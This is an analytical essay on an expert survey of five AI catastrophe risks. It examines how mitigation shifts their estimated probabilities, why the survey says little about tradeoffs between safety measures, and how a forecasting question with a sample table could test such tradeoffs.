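With mitigation, the probability of power centralization falls from 18% to 11%, but its share of the five risks' summed probabilities rises from 19% to 22%. The share rises because the other risks, taken together, fall faster. The sum drops by 46%, from 94 points under business as usual to 51, while power centralization drops by 39%. If power centralization had fallen as fast as the sum, it would have reached 9.8%.

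That difference of about one point is weak evidence for any theory. The 95% confidence interval for the starting figure alone runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, and rounding in the later figures could put the new share anywhere from 20% to 23%. The order of the five risks also hardly changes. One expert called power centralization perhaps the most persistent risk, because the companies building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. That would make the risk hard to reduce even if no safety measure made it worse.

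The categories overlap, so the sum of 94 points is not total risk. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, which include a model's ability to help design weapons. Competitive dynamics are mainly a cause of other catastrophes. Without dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, power centralization has a much larger share, 32% before mitigation and 34% after, but it still rises by about two points.

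The researchers did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the five catastrophes are probably correlated. If the five were independent, mitigation would lower this chance from 65% to 42%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would fall from 21.5% to 12%. The survey therefore suggests that mitigation would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, unless it also made the catastrophes much less likely to coincide. It gives little idea of how high that chance is.

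The levels may be too high. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than the best general forecasters do, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Of the 826 experts invited, 163 completed the survey. The shares may also be distorted. They would stay the same if everyone exaggerated every risk by the same factor, but between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, depending on their expertise, and different groups may have exaggerated by different amounts.

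The researchers also acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, though either would count as catastrophic. Someone who agrees could consider power centralization the most serious of the five both before and after mitigation.

### Why the survey says little about tradeoffs

These results count slightly against the most pessimistic view. If most experts had expected ordinary mitigation to bring about a dictatorship, they presumably would not have lowered the chance of catastrophic power centralization from 18% to 11%. However, the fall in every risk does not show that safety measures don't conflict.

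The experts judged each risk separately, and only in the fields they knew. A specialist in biological weapons might have imagined strict licences for AI models and rated weapons much lower, while a specialist in competition might have imagined antitrust action and rated power centralization lower. Each rating could be sensible on its own, even though the licences would undo some of the antitrust action. The researchers kept the description of mitigation brief because they worried that a specific budget would sway the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

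The mitigation scenario also covers efforts against every AI risk at once, so its estimates can hide a side effect of one effort. Suppose antitrust rules and independent oversight cut the chance of a power centralization catastrophe from 18% to 8%, but restricting models to prevent cyberattacks adds 3 points. The result is 11%, the figure the experts gave. It would also be 11% if the rules and oversight cut the risk by 7 points and the restrictions had no side effect. The survey can't distinguish these cases, and the researchers say they did not explicitly examine the side effects of mitigation.

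### A question that would test for a tradeoff

Surveys and forecasts that ask whether reducing one AI risk would raise another are hard to find. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) came close, with 327 forecasts from 67 people on whether a state's AI-enabled attack would seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. An answer would help a government decide how much to spend on defence, but it would not show whether the victim would then neglect safety testing or put its laboratories under central control.

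A better question would name the policy and ask the same person about all the risks. For example, suppose a foreign state uses AI to shut down power in several American cities for a week. Congress then either passes no new AI law or allows only licensed companies to offer models above a stated level of hacking ability. Forecasters would estimate the chance of each catastrophe over the next five years in both cases, and in a third case without an attack. They would also estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, so nobody would have to guess how much the risks overlap. One person's answers might look like this:

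| Catastrophe within five years | No attack | Attack, no new law | Attack, then licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10% | 15% | 9% |
| Misalignment | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Power concentration | 6% | 7% | 11% |
| At least one | 20% | 26% | 23% |

The first two columns show the effects this forecaster expects from the attack. The last two show that they expect licensing to involve a tradeoff but still lower total risk by 3 points.

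Congress would be more likely to pass a strict law if the attack had been especially bad or if officials knew that another was coming. A forecaster might infer this from the law's passage and give higher probabilities in the licensing case, even if the law itself made people safer. The question's wording has to prevent this mistake, for example by describing the same attack and intelligence in both cases and telling forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decided whether the law passed.

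Scoring these forecasts would take five years, and most of the catastrophes will probably never happen. Forecasters could therefore also predict things that researchers can check within a year, such as how many companies offer frontier models, how many weeks they spend testing them, and how many outside researchers have access. If forecasters correctly predicted that licensing would reduce the number of companies, their estimates of power concentration would deserve more weight, although a drop in the number of companies is much less extreme than a dictatorship.
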